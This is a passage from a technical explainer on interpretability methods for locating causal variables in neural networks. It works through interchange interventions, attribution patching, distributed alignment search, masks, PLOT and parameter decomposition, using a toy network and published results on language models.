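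Researchers still need invariant pairs, which can show that a part contains too much. The source (3, 2, 4) has the same c as the base, and swapping units 1 and 2 together gives the correct "yes, yes". With (2, 0, 1) as the source, the same swap gives "yes, no", although nothing should have changed.

Sensitive pairs can be uninformative too. A source of (2, 1, 9) raises S from 2 to 3, which makes the pair sensitive, but 3 still doesn't exceed 4. The predicted output doesn't change, so a swap that has no effect would still score as correct. Pairs where the swap should change the output matter most in tasks like this one.

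Pairs also have to distinguish the variable from other variables the part might hold. In the box question, the right answer is the fourth option, labeled D. For such questions, Mueller and colleagues use three kinds of source, which change the order of the options, the letters, or both. The table shows what the model should print after a swap, depending on what the part holds.

| Right answer in the source | If the part holds the position | If the part holds the letter |
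|---|---|---|
| Second option, labeled B | B | B |
| Fourth option, labeled X | D | X |
| Second option, labeled Z | B | Z |

The first source can't distinguish the two hypotheses. The second can, but the position hypothesis predicts no change, so a part with no influence would also pass. The third is the most informative because each hypothesis predicts a different new letter.

Mueller and colleagues say that the source largely defines the task. If a prompt should end with Mary's name rather than John's, and the source replaces Mary with a random name, the experiment tests how the model chooses Mary over a random name, not how it chooses between Mary and John.

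### Searching from coarse to fine

The toy network has seven possible sets of units to swap. A layer with 1,000 neurons has almost half a million pairs alone, so nobody can test every combination. Researchers usually start with large parts and divide the promising ones.

Researchers often begin with the residual stream, swapping the whole vector at one token position in one layer. In a model with 32 layers, a 40-token prompt has 1,280 such vectors. Researchers can usually use the task to choose which tokens to try. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the prompt and the letter of the right answer, in every layer. Once researchers find a layer and token where swapping has a large effect, they can test the attention heads and MLP blocks that write to that position, and then individual neurons or directions.

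Swaps of whole vectors are hard to interpret near either end of the network. Copying every vector in the first layer amounts to replacing the prompt, and copying the last vector before the output transfers the source's answer, so neither swap would show where the model computed anything. Swaps are informative in the layers in between, where they start or stop having the predicted effect.

The first pass can also miss the right place. In the toy network, swapping the whole hidden layer fails the test for S, although the layer contains S. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues found that with multiple-choice questions, swapping the full vector worked in some layers but did poorly on average, because the vector contained both the position and the letter and the swap moved both. It is therefore safer to rank places by their coarse scores than to rule out every place with a low score.

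Starting with a coarse search can save a lot of time. Chang and colleagues looked for where Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, encodes the answer position and answer letter. Searching every layer with a method that learns which directions to swap took about eight and a half hours. When they first picked a promising layer for each variable and ran the same method only there, it took 25 minutes, and average IIA fell only from 0.896 to 0.875.

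### Estimating a swap without running it

Each exact swap needs its own run of the network, so testing all 1,024 attention heads in Olmo on a single pair of prompts takes more than 1,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these swaps with two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how each number in the network affects the output (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*).

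The researcher first chooses a number m that summarizes the output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The estimate for a part is then

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) · gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which m changes as the part's activation changes, measured on the base input. If the part is a vector, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

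For the first output of the toy network, m could be S − c, which is positive when the answer is "yes". The original source (3, 2, 9) raises unit 1 by 3, and m rises by 1 when S rises by 1, so the estimate is +3. Unit 2 rises by 5, and m falls by 1 when c rises by 1, so the estimate is −5. Unit 3 has a gradient of zero, so its estimate is 0. All three estimates are exact because m is a linear function of the units.

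But unit 2 has the largest effect even though it doesn't hold S. Attribution patching estimates how much a part affects the output, but doesn't check whether the output changes in the way a causal model predicts. Researchers can use it to shortlist parts, then test those parts with real swaps.

When the network isn't linear, the estimate can be too small or too large, depending on where the researcher measures the gradient. Suppose the toy network replaces negative scores with zero, so that m becomes max(0, S − c). On the base input, S − c is −2, so m is 0 and a small change in S doesn't affect it. The gradient and the estimate are therefore both zero, but the actual swap raises m to 1. In the opposite direction, from S = 5 to S = 2 with c fixed at 4, the estimate is −3, but the true change is only −1.

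Syed and colleagues found similar errors in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. Estimated and exact effects were only weakly correlated (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the exact effects. But keeping the connections with the highest estimates recovered known circuits better overall than an earlier method that relied on exact swaps. The estimates may therefore be good enough for ranking parts, even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong.

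The method fails completely when m is the distance between the model's output before and after the swap, a definition some researchers use. That distance is zero before any swap and can't go lower, so its gradient is zero for every part.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors across 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects in each combination, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who shortlisted the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

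Most of the error was traced to the layers after the part. A neuron's own activation function poorly predicted how wrong the estimate would be, and correcting for that function alone made the estimates much worse.

A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps from base to source instead of using only the gradient at the base. In the toy network with max(0, S − c), three equal steps from S = 2 to S = 5 have midpoints at 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The gradients there are 0, 0 and 1, so the average is one third, and multiplying by the change of 3 in S gives 1, the true effect. The exact match is partly luck, since five steps give 1.2 and ten give 0.9. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also takes gradients at the midpoints of the steps, because for smooth functions the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

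Zhang and Wang compared this with their own correction, which also accounts for how quickly the gradient is changing. The table gives the average errors for some of their models. In the names task, the model has to work out which of two people receives something, and in the facts task it has to complete a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Zhang and Wang's correction, 5 steps |
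|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | not run | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | not run | 48.7% |

Both corrections work well for names but barely help with facts. The larger errors on facts may come partly from a cruder change to the prompt. In the source prompt for names, one name was swapped for another, while in the one for facts, a word or word fragment near the start was replaced with a random one.

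Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on the largest models because they estimated that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. That estimate is for a version that treats each head separately. Mueller and colleagues used a version that takes less compute. It moves the whole input from base to source, typically in five steps, and covers all parts at once.

Researchers can also use a few exact swaps to correct the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a given prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components exactly, took the median error, and added it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. They used their remaining exact swaps on the components with the largest estimates. On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average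 error by 17% to 26% compared with using all the exact swaps on the components with the largest estimates.

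## How is a variable found when it is spread over many units?

Swapping one hidden unit was enough to test for S in the toy network because that unit encoded only S. When a variable is instead a pattern across many units, swapping them one at a time can miss it. Researchers then have to swap the activity along a direction that combines the units, and they need a way to find that direction.

### The toy network with its units mixed

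A network can do the same calculation as before but mix the two quantities, so that unit 1 holds (S + c)/√2 and unit 2 holds (S − c)/√2. This version omits unit 3, which never affected the output. The mixing rotates the layer's axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. It loses no information, because adding the two units and dividing by √2 gives S, and subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 and dividing by √2 gives c. If the outgoing weights do this arithmetic, the network gives the same answers as before on every input.

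For the same pair of inputs, where S and c are 2 and 4 in the base and 5 and 9 in the source, the causal model again predicts "yes, yes".

| Part swapped | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Resulting S | Resulting c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | −1.41 | 2 | 4 | no, yes |
| Unit 1 | 9.90 | −1.41 | 6 | 8 | no, yes |
| Unit 2 | 4.24 | −2.83 | 1 | 5 | no, yes |
| Both units | 9.90 | −2.83 | 5 | 9 | no, yes |
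| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 6.36 | 0.71 | 5 | 4 | yes, yes |

No combination of units gives the predicted output. Swapping unit 1 alone produces S = 6 and c = 8, values that occur in neither input.

Swapping along the direction (1, 1)/√2 works. The experimenter measures how far each vector extends in that direction by adding its two units and dividing by √2, which gives S. S is 2 for the base and 5 for the source, so the experimenter moves the base vector 3 further along the direction, which raises each unit by about 2.12. Nothing at right angles to the direction changes, so c stays at 4. The network ends up in exactly the state it would reach on the input (3, 2, 4).

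### Learning the direction from swaps

In the toy network, the direction follows from the formulas for the two units, but nobody has such formulas for a trained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by gradient descent. The swap it uses is

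h ← h_base + RᵀR(h_source − h_base)

where h is the activation vector at the chosen place, with d numbers in it. R is a matrix with k rows, each of which is a direction of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Multiplying the difference between source and base by R gives k numbers, the amounts by which the two inputs differ along each direction. Multiplying those by Rᵀ, which is R with its rows and columns exchanged, turns them back into a change to all d units. In the toy network, R has the single row (1, 1)/√2. The source differs from the base by (5.66, −1.41), R turns this into 3, and Rᵀ turns the 3 into (2.12, 2.12).

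R starts out random. For each pair of inputs, the causal model computes the output yᵢ that the network should give after the swap, and training adjusts R to make that output more likely:

loss(R) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | base bᵢ, source sᵢ, swap along R)

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so only the choice of directions changes. The loss uses probabilities instead of IIA because IIA counts matching outputs, and a small change to R usually does not change any output. The gradient of IIA would therefore usually be zero, so gradient descent could not use it to improve R.

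A single pair doesn't determine the direction. In the toy network, directions up to 14 degrees off on one side and 28 degrees off on the other also give "yes, yes" for the pair above. Other pairs narrow the range. Suppose S = 3 in both the base and the source, while c = 4 in the base and 10 in the source. Swapping S should change nothing. But swapping along a direction tilted 20 degrees toward c raises S to 4.9 and c only to 4.7, so the first output wrongly changes to "yes".

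DAS requires a causal model, a set of input pairs, a place in the network, and the number of directions k. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require the variable's value on each input, because R is trained only on the outputs that the causal model predicts. A poor choice of any of the four can make the search fail even when the network encodes the variable.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that reads two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed causal model computes a yes-or-no variable for whether each pair matches, then compares the two. In the first hidden layer, they found subspaces for both variables with an IIA of 1.00, while a search through groups of neighboring neurons reached only 0.60. By the third layer, the best DAS score was 0.53, about chance, so the two variables were no longer separately available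 there.

They then tested whether the subspace for the first pair encodes whether the two objects match, or just the objects themselves, from which later layers could compute the answer. They trained another rotation inside the subspace to look for a smaller part that encoded the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 0.5, so the subspace seems to encode whether the objects match.

The same check gave a different result for BERT. The 2020 experiment on negation had confirmed the word relation in BERT only within small groups of examples. With DAS, Geiger and colleagues found subspaces for the word relation and for negation in BERT's ninth layer that gave the predicted output on every pair. But the subspace for the word relation split almost perfectly into two smaller ones, each holding the identity of one word. It was therefore closer to a record of the two words than to a stored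 relation, and the perfect IIA had not shown this.

### How many directions?

Researchers have to try different values of k in DAS because they don't know in advance how many directions a variable occupies. For a vector with 1,024 numbers, a complete search would mean training DAS 1,024 times at each place. In practice, they try a few values and may miss the right one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the directions. It rotates the whole vector and puts a movable boundary b among the rotated coordinates. Coordinates below the boundary come from the source, and those above it come from the base. Gradient descent can't move a sharp boundary, so coordinate j comes partly from each, with the source's share given by

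mⱼ = σ((b − j)/β)

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe. (With several variables, each has a lower boundary as well.) The temperature β sets how gradual the change is. If b is 10 and β is 5, coordinate 5 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 15 takes 27%. With β at 0.5, these become almost exactly 100% and 0%. β shrinks during training, so the boundary sharpens, and for the final test every coordinate comes entirely from one input or the other.

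Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and then a price, with instructions to say yes only if the price fell within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four causal models that solve the task perfectly and looked for each one's intermediate variables in Alpaca.

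| Causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the price against the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Checks it against both limits separately | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Measures its distance from the midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Stores the two limits as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The models that compare the price with a limit fit much better than the other two. The comparison results appeared most clearly around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price. The swap was less effective at the next few tokens, then became effective again at the last token. Wu and colleagues took this to suggest that the network computes the comparisons early and copies them to the end of the prompt when it needs them.

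Transfer to new prompts is better evidence than the scores themselves, because the rotation R was not fitted to those prompts. The researchers trained R on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars and tested it on the range from 2.51 to 5.51, where the best IIA was still about 0.95. R also worked when the answer words changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", except in the last few layers at the end of the prompt, which would make sense if those layers already determine the output word.

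In successful runs, each variable took up 5% to 10% of the representation. For Alpaca's vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is roughly 200 to 400 directions, although a single direction could store a yes-or-no value. The learned size is therefore better understood as the number of directions the swap uses than as the minimum needed to encode the variable.

### Splitting the activations first

DAS searches for directions that match a particular variable. Another approach is to split the activations into pieces without reference to any variable, and then look for pieces that match the variable of interest. Researchers can reuse the same pieces for many variables, and they can't have tailored the pieces to the hypothesis they are testing.

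Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to make the split. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the mixed toy network, PCA can find S without using its values. If a, b and c vary independently and by the same amount, S = a + b has twice the variance of c, so the first component is (1, 1)/√2.

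This depends on the inputs, though. If c had the same variance as S, no direction would stand out. If the variances stayed as before but S and c had a correlation of 0.35, the first component would be 22.5 degrees off, too far to pass the test on the pair where only c differs.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make a different kind of split. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as

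h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, and each f is a number that gives how active that feature is. The dictionary usually has many more directions than h has numbers, but training pushes most of the f values to zero on any one input. The directions don't have to be at right angles to one another, so an SAE can represent features in superposition. To swap a feature, an experimenter replaces its f with the value from the source and converts the result back into an activation vector.

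Both of these methods split up what the units contain, whether or not the network uses it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, instead split up what the units do to the output. Their method, CODEC, starts with each unit's contribution, which in its simplest form is

contribution = activation × gradient of the output with respect to that activation

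If the output of the original toy network, before the mixing, is S − c, then on the base input unit 1 contributes 2, unit 2 contributes −4 and unit 3 contributes 0. Unit 3 holds a perfect copy of S, so PCA or an SAE would include it in a pattern with unit 1. CODEC would leave it out because it has no effect on the output. Contributions also have a sign, so they can distinguish a unit that supports an answer from one that is just as active but counts against it.

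Melander and colleagues tested CODEC on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They calculated contributions using integrated gradients with ten steps rather than a single gradient, then added them up within each channel, a group of units that look for the same feature in different parts of an image. They trained an SAE on the results from 50,000 images. Each pattern the SAE learned, which they call a mode, is a set of channels that tend to affect the output together.

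The SAE had no access to the image labels, but its modes matched the classes better than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues took the two modes that best matched the class "black widow" and removed the 2% of channels that these modes singled out. This greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and had little effect on other classes.

This shows that CODEC can find channels that matter for a class. It doesn't show that a mode plays the role of a variable in a causal model, because the researchers chose the modes by their correlation with class labels and tested them by removing channels. To test for a variable, researchers would have to copy values from one image's run into another's and compare the result with the causal model's prediction.

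### Choosing the pieces with a mask

Once the activations are in pieces, researchers have to choose the ones that belong to the variable. With 100 pieces there are about 10³⁰ possible choices, so they learn the choice by gradient descent as well. They give each piece a number m between 0 and 1 and replace its value with

(1 − m) · base value + m · source value

They adjust all the m values together to minimize

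−(logit of the output the causal model predicts) + λ Σ m

The λ term penalizes every piece that takes part in the swap, so a piece's m falls to zero unless swapping that piece helps enough. After training, researchers round each m to 0 or 1. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) used this method to choose among directions in a model's activations, with 80 examples to train the mask and another 80 to validate it.

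The technique began with whole components instead of directions. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) studied how LLaMA-13B retrieves the value of x when a prompt assigns numbers to x and y and asks for their sum or difference. They considered all 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks, and described the part they wanted with two requirements, or desiderata. The swap should change the answer to the source's answer when the source has a different value of x, but leave the answer alone when the source has a different operation, such as minus in place of plus.

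With only the first requirement, the mask picked ten late MLP blocks. Swapping these gave the source's answer 93% of the time, but when only the operation differed, the model kept its original answer just 11% of the time, probably because these blocks write the final result, which depends on the operation. With both requirements, the mask picked nine attention heads, mostly in the middle of the model, and one MLP block. The two scores were then 84% and 82%. They were about as high with multiplication, which Davies and colleagues had left out of the training. The researchers graded only the first digit of each answer, so the test was somewhat lenient.

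The requirements serve the same purpose as the sensitive and invariant pairs in an interchange intervention test. Without the invariant ones, the mask selected components that strongly affected the answer but didn't hold the variable.

A mask can also find components that only have an effect together, as *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) points out, and it takes much less computation than testing them by brute force. The same procedure works for features, as long as gradients can pass through the conversion from features back to activations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this procedure differential binary masking. Mueller and colleagues applied it to neurons, principal components and SAE features.

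A mask can only select from the parts into which the network has been split. In the mixed toy network, a mask over the two units has four possible settings, and the table of swaps shows that all of them fail. After PCA with independent inputs, a mask that keeps the first component and drops the second succeeds.

Masks also have far fewer values to learn than DAS. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers in its residual stream at each token, so a mask over them has 2,304 values. DAS with 32 directions at the same place has to learn 73,728 numbers, though they aren't all free because the directions have to stay at right angles to each other. The extra freedom helps DAS find directions that no ready-made piece matches, but it also makes it easier to find a direction that works by chance.

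### What each approach assumes about storage

According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), DAS tests the hypothesis that a rotation or similar transformation can separate the activations into orthogonal subspaces, with one for each variable and one for everything that doesn't matter for the behaviour.

This was true of the mixed toy network, but a network could also store S along (1, 0) and c along (1, 1)/√2, only 45 degrees apart. Only the direction (1, −1)/√2 shows the difference in S between base and source without any influence from c. Swapping along it raises S from 2 to 5 but also lowers c from 4 to 1.9, so the output is "yes, no" instead of "yes, yes". No swap along a single direction here can both read S without influence from c and leave c unchanged.

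An SAE could in principle handle this case, since its directions may overlap. It would add 3 along (1, 0) and leave c unchanged. But SAEs rely on only a few features being active at once, and S and c are active on almost every input. An answer position suits an SAE better because only one of its four values applies to any question. Even so, the SAE might split "fourth option" into several narrower features, or merge it with something that often occurs with it.

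Researchers who use PCA assume, as with DAS, that the directions are at right angles. They also assume that the variable is one of the main sources of variation and isn't correlated with the others. Those who use CODEC assume that the units carrying a variable tend to affect the output together, and the patterns they find depend on which output they choose to explain. With any split, applying a mask means assuming that the variable consists of whole pieces, because a mask can't separate parts of two variables within a single piece.

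Researchers usually run all these swaps on the assumption that variables occupy straight directions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Boundless DAS could miss a variable that the network stores in a highly non-linear way, so a failed search is not evidence that the variable is absent.

### Matching variables to places by their effects

DAS and masks both need a starting location, and trying every location can take hours. PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport) searches many locations at once by comparing the effects of swaps. Chang and colleagues use it either on its own or to decide where to run DAS.

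PLOT first records an effect signature for each variable and each candidate part, called a site. A variable's signature lists how the causal model's output changes over many pairs when the variable takes its source value. A site's signature lists how the network's output changes over the same pairs when the site takes its source value. A variable might be a whole number and a site a vector of 2,304 numbers, which are hard to compare directly, but both produce changes in the same output.

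The original toy network illustrates this. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and list the change in each of its two outputs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and c in the base | 2 and 4 | 5 and 9 | 2 and 4 |
| S and c in the source | 5 and 9 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 1 |
| Change from swapping S | +1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Change from swapping c | 0, 0 | +1, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Change from swapping unit 1 | +1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
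| Change from swapping unit 2 | 0, 0 | +1, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Change from swapping unit 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Unit 1 has the same signature as S, and unit 2 has the same signature as c. In a real network, the signatures match only approximately, and they usually record changes in probabilities or logits instead of whole answers.

The next step is to match the variables to the sites. Optimal transport is a mathematical technique for moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. If uᵢ is the signature of variable i and vⱼ is the signature of site j, PLOT looks for weights Πᵢⱼ that minimize

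Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖²

so that most of a variable's weight goes to sites with similar effects. PLOT adds a small penalty that spreads the weights out a little and makes the calculation fast. In the standard version, all variables send out equal amounts and all sites receive equal amounts.

Requiring every site to receive its full share is a problem when some sites are irrelevant. In the toy network, two variables, S and c, each send out 1/2, and three units must each receive 1/3. The optimal plan sends 1/3 from S to unit 1, 1/3 from c to unit 2, and the remaining 1/6 from each variable to unit 3, even though unit 3 does nothing. PLOT can instead use unbalanced optimal transport, which lets sites receive less than their share.

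The difference was large for Gemma-2-2B. In all five runs, the standard version chose layer 6 for the answer position, where swapping the whole vector gave an IIA of 0. The unbalanced version chose layer 17 or 19, where the same swap gave an IIA between 0.69 and 0.78.

The weights indicate where to swap but not how strongly, so PLOT's third step calibrates the swap on new pairs. It keeps the K sites with the largest weights for a variable, rescales those weights to add up to 1, and multiplies them by an overall strength λ. Each site moves from its base value toward its source value by its own share of λ. PLOT tries several values of K and λ and keeps the combination with the highest IIA. In one run on the matching task with four objects, the best combination for one of the variables was K = 6 and λ = 6, which is a full swap on average for each of the six neurons. The reported scores come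 from a third set of pairs.

PLOT can repeat the matching at a finer scale. For a language model, it first matches the variables to whole layers, tests the six layers with the most weight for each variable, and keeps the best one. It then divides that layer into blocks of neurons or groups of principal components and matches again. If the goal is to guide DAS, PLOT stops after choosing the layer, and DAS learns the directions within it.

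The choice of pieces matters for PLOT as it does for masks. In the mixed toy network, the first output is "yes" only if unit 2 is positive. Unit 2 is −1.41 in the base and −2.83 in the source, so moving it toward the source at any strength makes it more negative. PLOT would therefore fail on the units but could succeed on the principal components.

### How well the matching works

Chang and colleagues tested PLOT on three tasks. In the matching task with four objects, where each test network had 48 hidden neurons, PLOT reached an average IIA of 0.993 without any rotation, compared with 0.997 for DAS. On a laptop, PLOT took 4 seconds and DAS took 184 seconds, because DAS had to train separately for each variable, layer and number of directions.

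Individual neurons did surprisingly well, given that an earlier search through groups of neurons by Geiger and colleagues scored only 0.60 on this task. The networks and test pairs were different, and the earlier search considered only neighboring neurons and changed them at full strength, while PLOT can combine scattered neurons and adjust the strength of the change. So finding a variable that is spread over several neurons doesn't always require a rotation, and a failed search through neurons may only mean that the search was too narrow.

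The second task was adding two four-digit binary numbers. A small recurrent network had learned to do this perfectly, reading one digit of each number at a time and keeping a running state of 16 values. The variables were the carries from the first three columns. PLOT correctly matched each carry to the state just after the network had read that column.

| Method | IIA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PLOT on neurons, one stage | 0.767 | 24.6 |
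| PLOT on neurons, two stages | 0.792 | 20.1 |
| PLOT on principal components, one stage | 0.900 | 24.7 |
| PLOT on principal components, two stages | 0.936 | 20.4 |
| DAS at the places PLOT chose | 0.991 | 15.2 |
| DAS everywhere | 0.991 | 54.7 |

Here the carries seem to lie along directions that span multiple neurons. In one run, the two-stage version of PLOT needed one, two and one principal components for the three carries, but 8, 16 and 8 neurons. The entire state has 16 neurons, so for the second carry PLOT had found the right moment but hadn't narrowed the location to a subset of neurons.

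The third task used the multiple-choice questions about colors. The search covered Gemma-2-2B's vector at the last token, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | IIA, answer position | IIA, answer letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT on neurons, one stage | 0.429 | 0.762 | 0.596 | 113 |
| PLOT on neurons, two stages | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 |
| PLOT on principal components, one stage | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.838 | 125 |
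| PLOT on principal components, two stages | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| Mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |
| DAS in the layers PLOT chose | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
| DAS in every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

Guiding DAS with PLOT reduced accuracy only slightly and was about 20 times faster, because it required fewer training runs. The full search trained DAS 520 times, trying ten different numbers of directions in each of 26 layers for both variables. The guided search needed only 20 runs because it tried one layer per variable. On binary addition, guidance cut the number of training runs from 60 to 15 and the time by a similar factor.

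Accuracy fell only on the answer position, where the IIA dropped from 0.922 to 0.881. The causal model computes this variable in its first step, so someone who cares mainly about it might prefer to take the extra time, or at least try a few neighboring layers.

PLOT is less impressive on its own, since a mask over principal components was about as accurate as its best version and took less than a quarter of the time. The optimal transport step isn't essential either. When Chang and colleagues replaced it with a direct measurement of each site's IIA, the two-stage version on neurons scored 0.853 instead of 0.833 and took half as long. Computing the signatures differently raised the transport version to 0.862, but the same signatures gave an IIA of only 0.009 when PLOT searched in a single stage. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a layer before searching within it.

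The multiple-choice test also used only sensitive pairs, whereas the other two tasks included invariant pairs. Its scores therefore wouldn't show whether a swap that moves the answer position correctly could also disturb the answer when the position should stay the same.

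## Can the weights themselves be split into parts?

DAS, masks and PLOT all search a network's activations. Even a successful search shows only where the answer position is encoded, not how the network computed it from the text. The weights determine that computation, so splitting them into parts could help explain it.

Splitting the weights could also make models easier to edit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that editing is hard with transcoders, a popular activation-based method. A transcoder is a small network trained to imitate an MLP block using a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. These features are part of the transcoder, so they don't correspond to particular weights in the original model.

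A single weight matrix usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, the company's own account of this research, gives the example of a model whose weights might encode both that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue, though most prompts need at most one of these facts. Parameter decomposition tries to write the weights as a sum of components so that each input needs only a few of them.

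### Clusters, class modules and weight masks

Filan and colleagues tried an earlier, simpler way of dividing the weights in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and larger weights as stronger links, and grouped the neurons so that most of the strong links fell within groups. Trained networks usually split more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But weak links between groups don't show what any group computes, and the method puts each neuron in exactly one group, which doesn't suit neurons that belong to several patterns.

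In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split small image classifiers into one module per output class. They could then replace a module or combine modules from different networks without retraining. This is useful for software engineering, but a module for the digit 7 doesn't show which intermediate quantities the network uses to classify an image as a 7.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze a network's weights and learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for a chosen subtask. They found that common networks often use different weights to perform the same operation in different places. A network may therefore compute a variable with several sets of weights, and a researcher who finds one set may miss the others.

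A mask over individual weights works best if each weight has a single function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by having a language model write a short description of when each weight matters and checking the description on new text. In transformers whose weights are mostly zero, 12% to 31% of the weights had a description that passed this check. The share was lower in ordinary transformers, where the useful parts are more likely to be patterns across many weights.

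### One matrix, two pieces

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show what such a pattern looks like. The matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂). None of its four weights is zero, so it doesn't seem to have separate parts. But it is the sum of two simpler matrices:

[[2, 1], [1, 2]] = 1.5 · (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + 0.5 · (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix UVᵀ. Given an input x, it computes the number V·x and outputs that number times U, so it reads from the direction V and writes to the direction U.

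| Input | Output of the full matrix | Output of the first piece | Output of the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The second piece contributes nothing on the input (1, 1), so an experimenter can remove it from the weights without changing the output. The same is true of the first piece on (1, −1). But on (1, 0), removing either piece changes the output.

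If most inputs were (1, 0) or (0, 1), a better split would be (2, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 2)(0, 1)ᵀ, because only one piece would act on each of those inputs. The best split therefore depends on which inputs the network receives, so researchers need a dataset as well as the weights to find it.

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, also gives the first split of this matrix. Parameter decomposition differs from it by allowing more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which are needed if the network stores features in superposition. It also takes the rest of the network into account, since later layers may ignore what a piece writes.

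### Checking that a piece is unnecessary

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which is a full set of weights for the network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, and keeps only the few with the largest estimates. Training adjusts the components so that these few reproduce the network's original output. The method worked on toy models, but the components take up a lot of memory. For a network with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers. The gradient estimates can also be wrong, for the same reasons as in attribution patching.

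In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed both problems with stochastic parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 contains about 2.4 million numbers, but a rank-one subcomponent needs only 3,840. The method trains a second network, rather than using gradients, to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input. A g of 1 means removing the subcomponent would change the output, and a g of 0 means it wouldn't.

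To check these predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, so the output should stay the same whether the subcomponent is present, absent or halfway in between. Training rewards outputs close to the original and penalizes high importances.

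Varying each subcomponent's strength separately is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones together. Suppose someone adds two extra pieces, (1, 0)(1, 1)ᵀ and its negative, to the split of [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. All four pieces still add up to the original matrix, and removing both extra pieces together never changes the output. But on the input (1, 1), removing only the negative one changes the output from (3, 3) to (5, 3), so varying the strengths separately at random would expose the fake pair.

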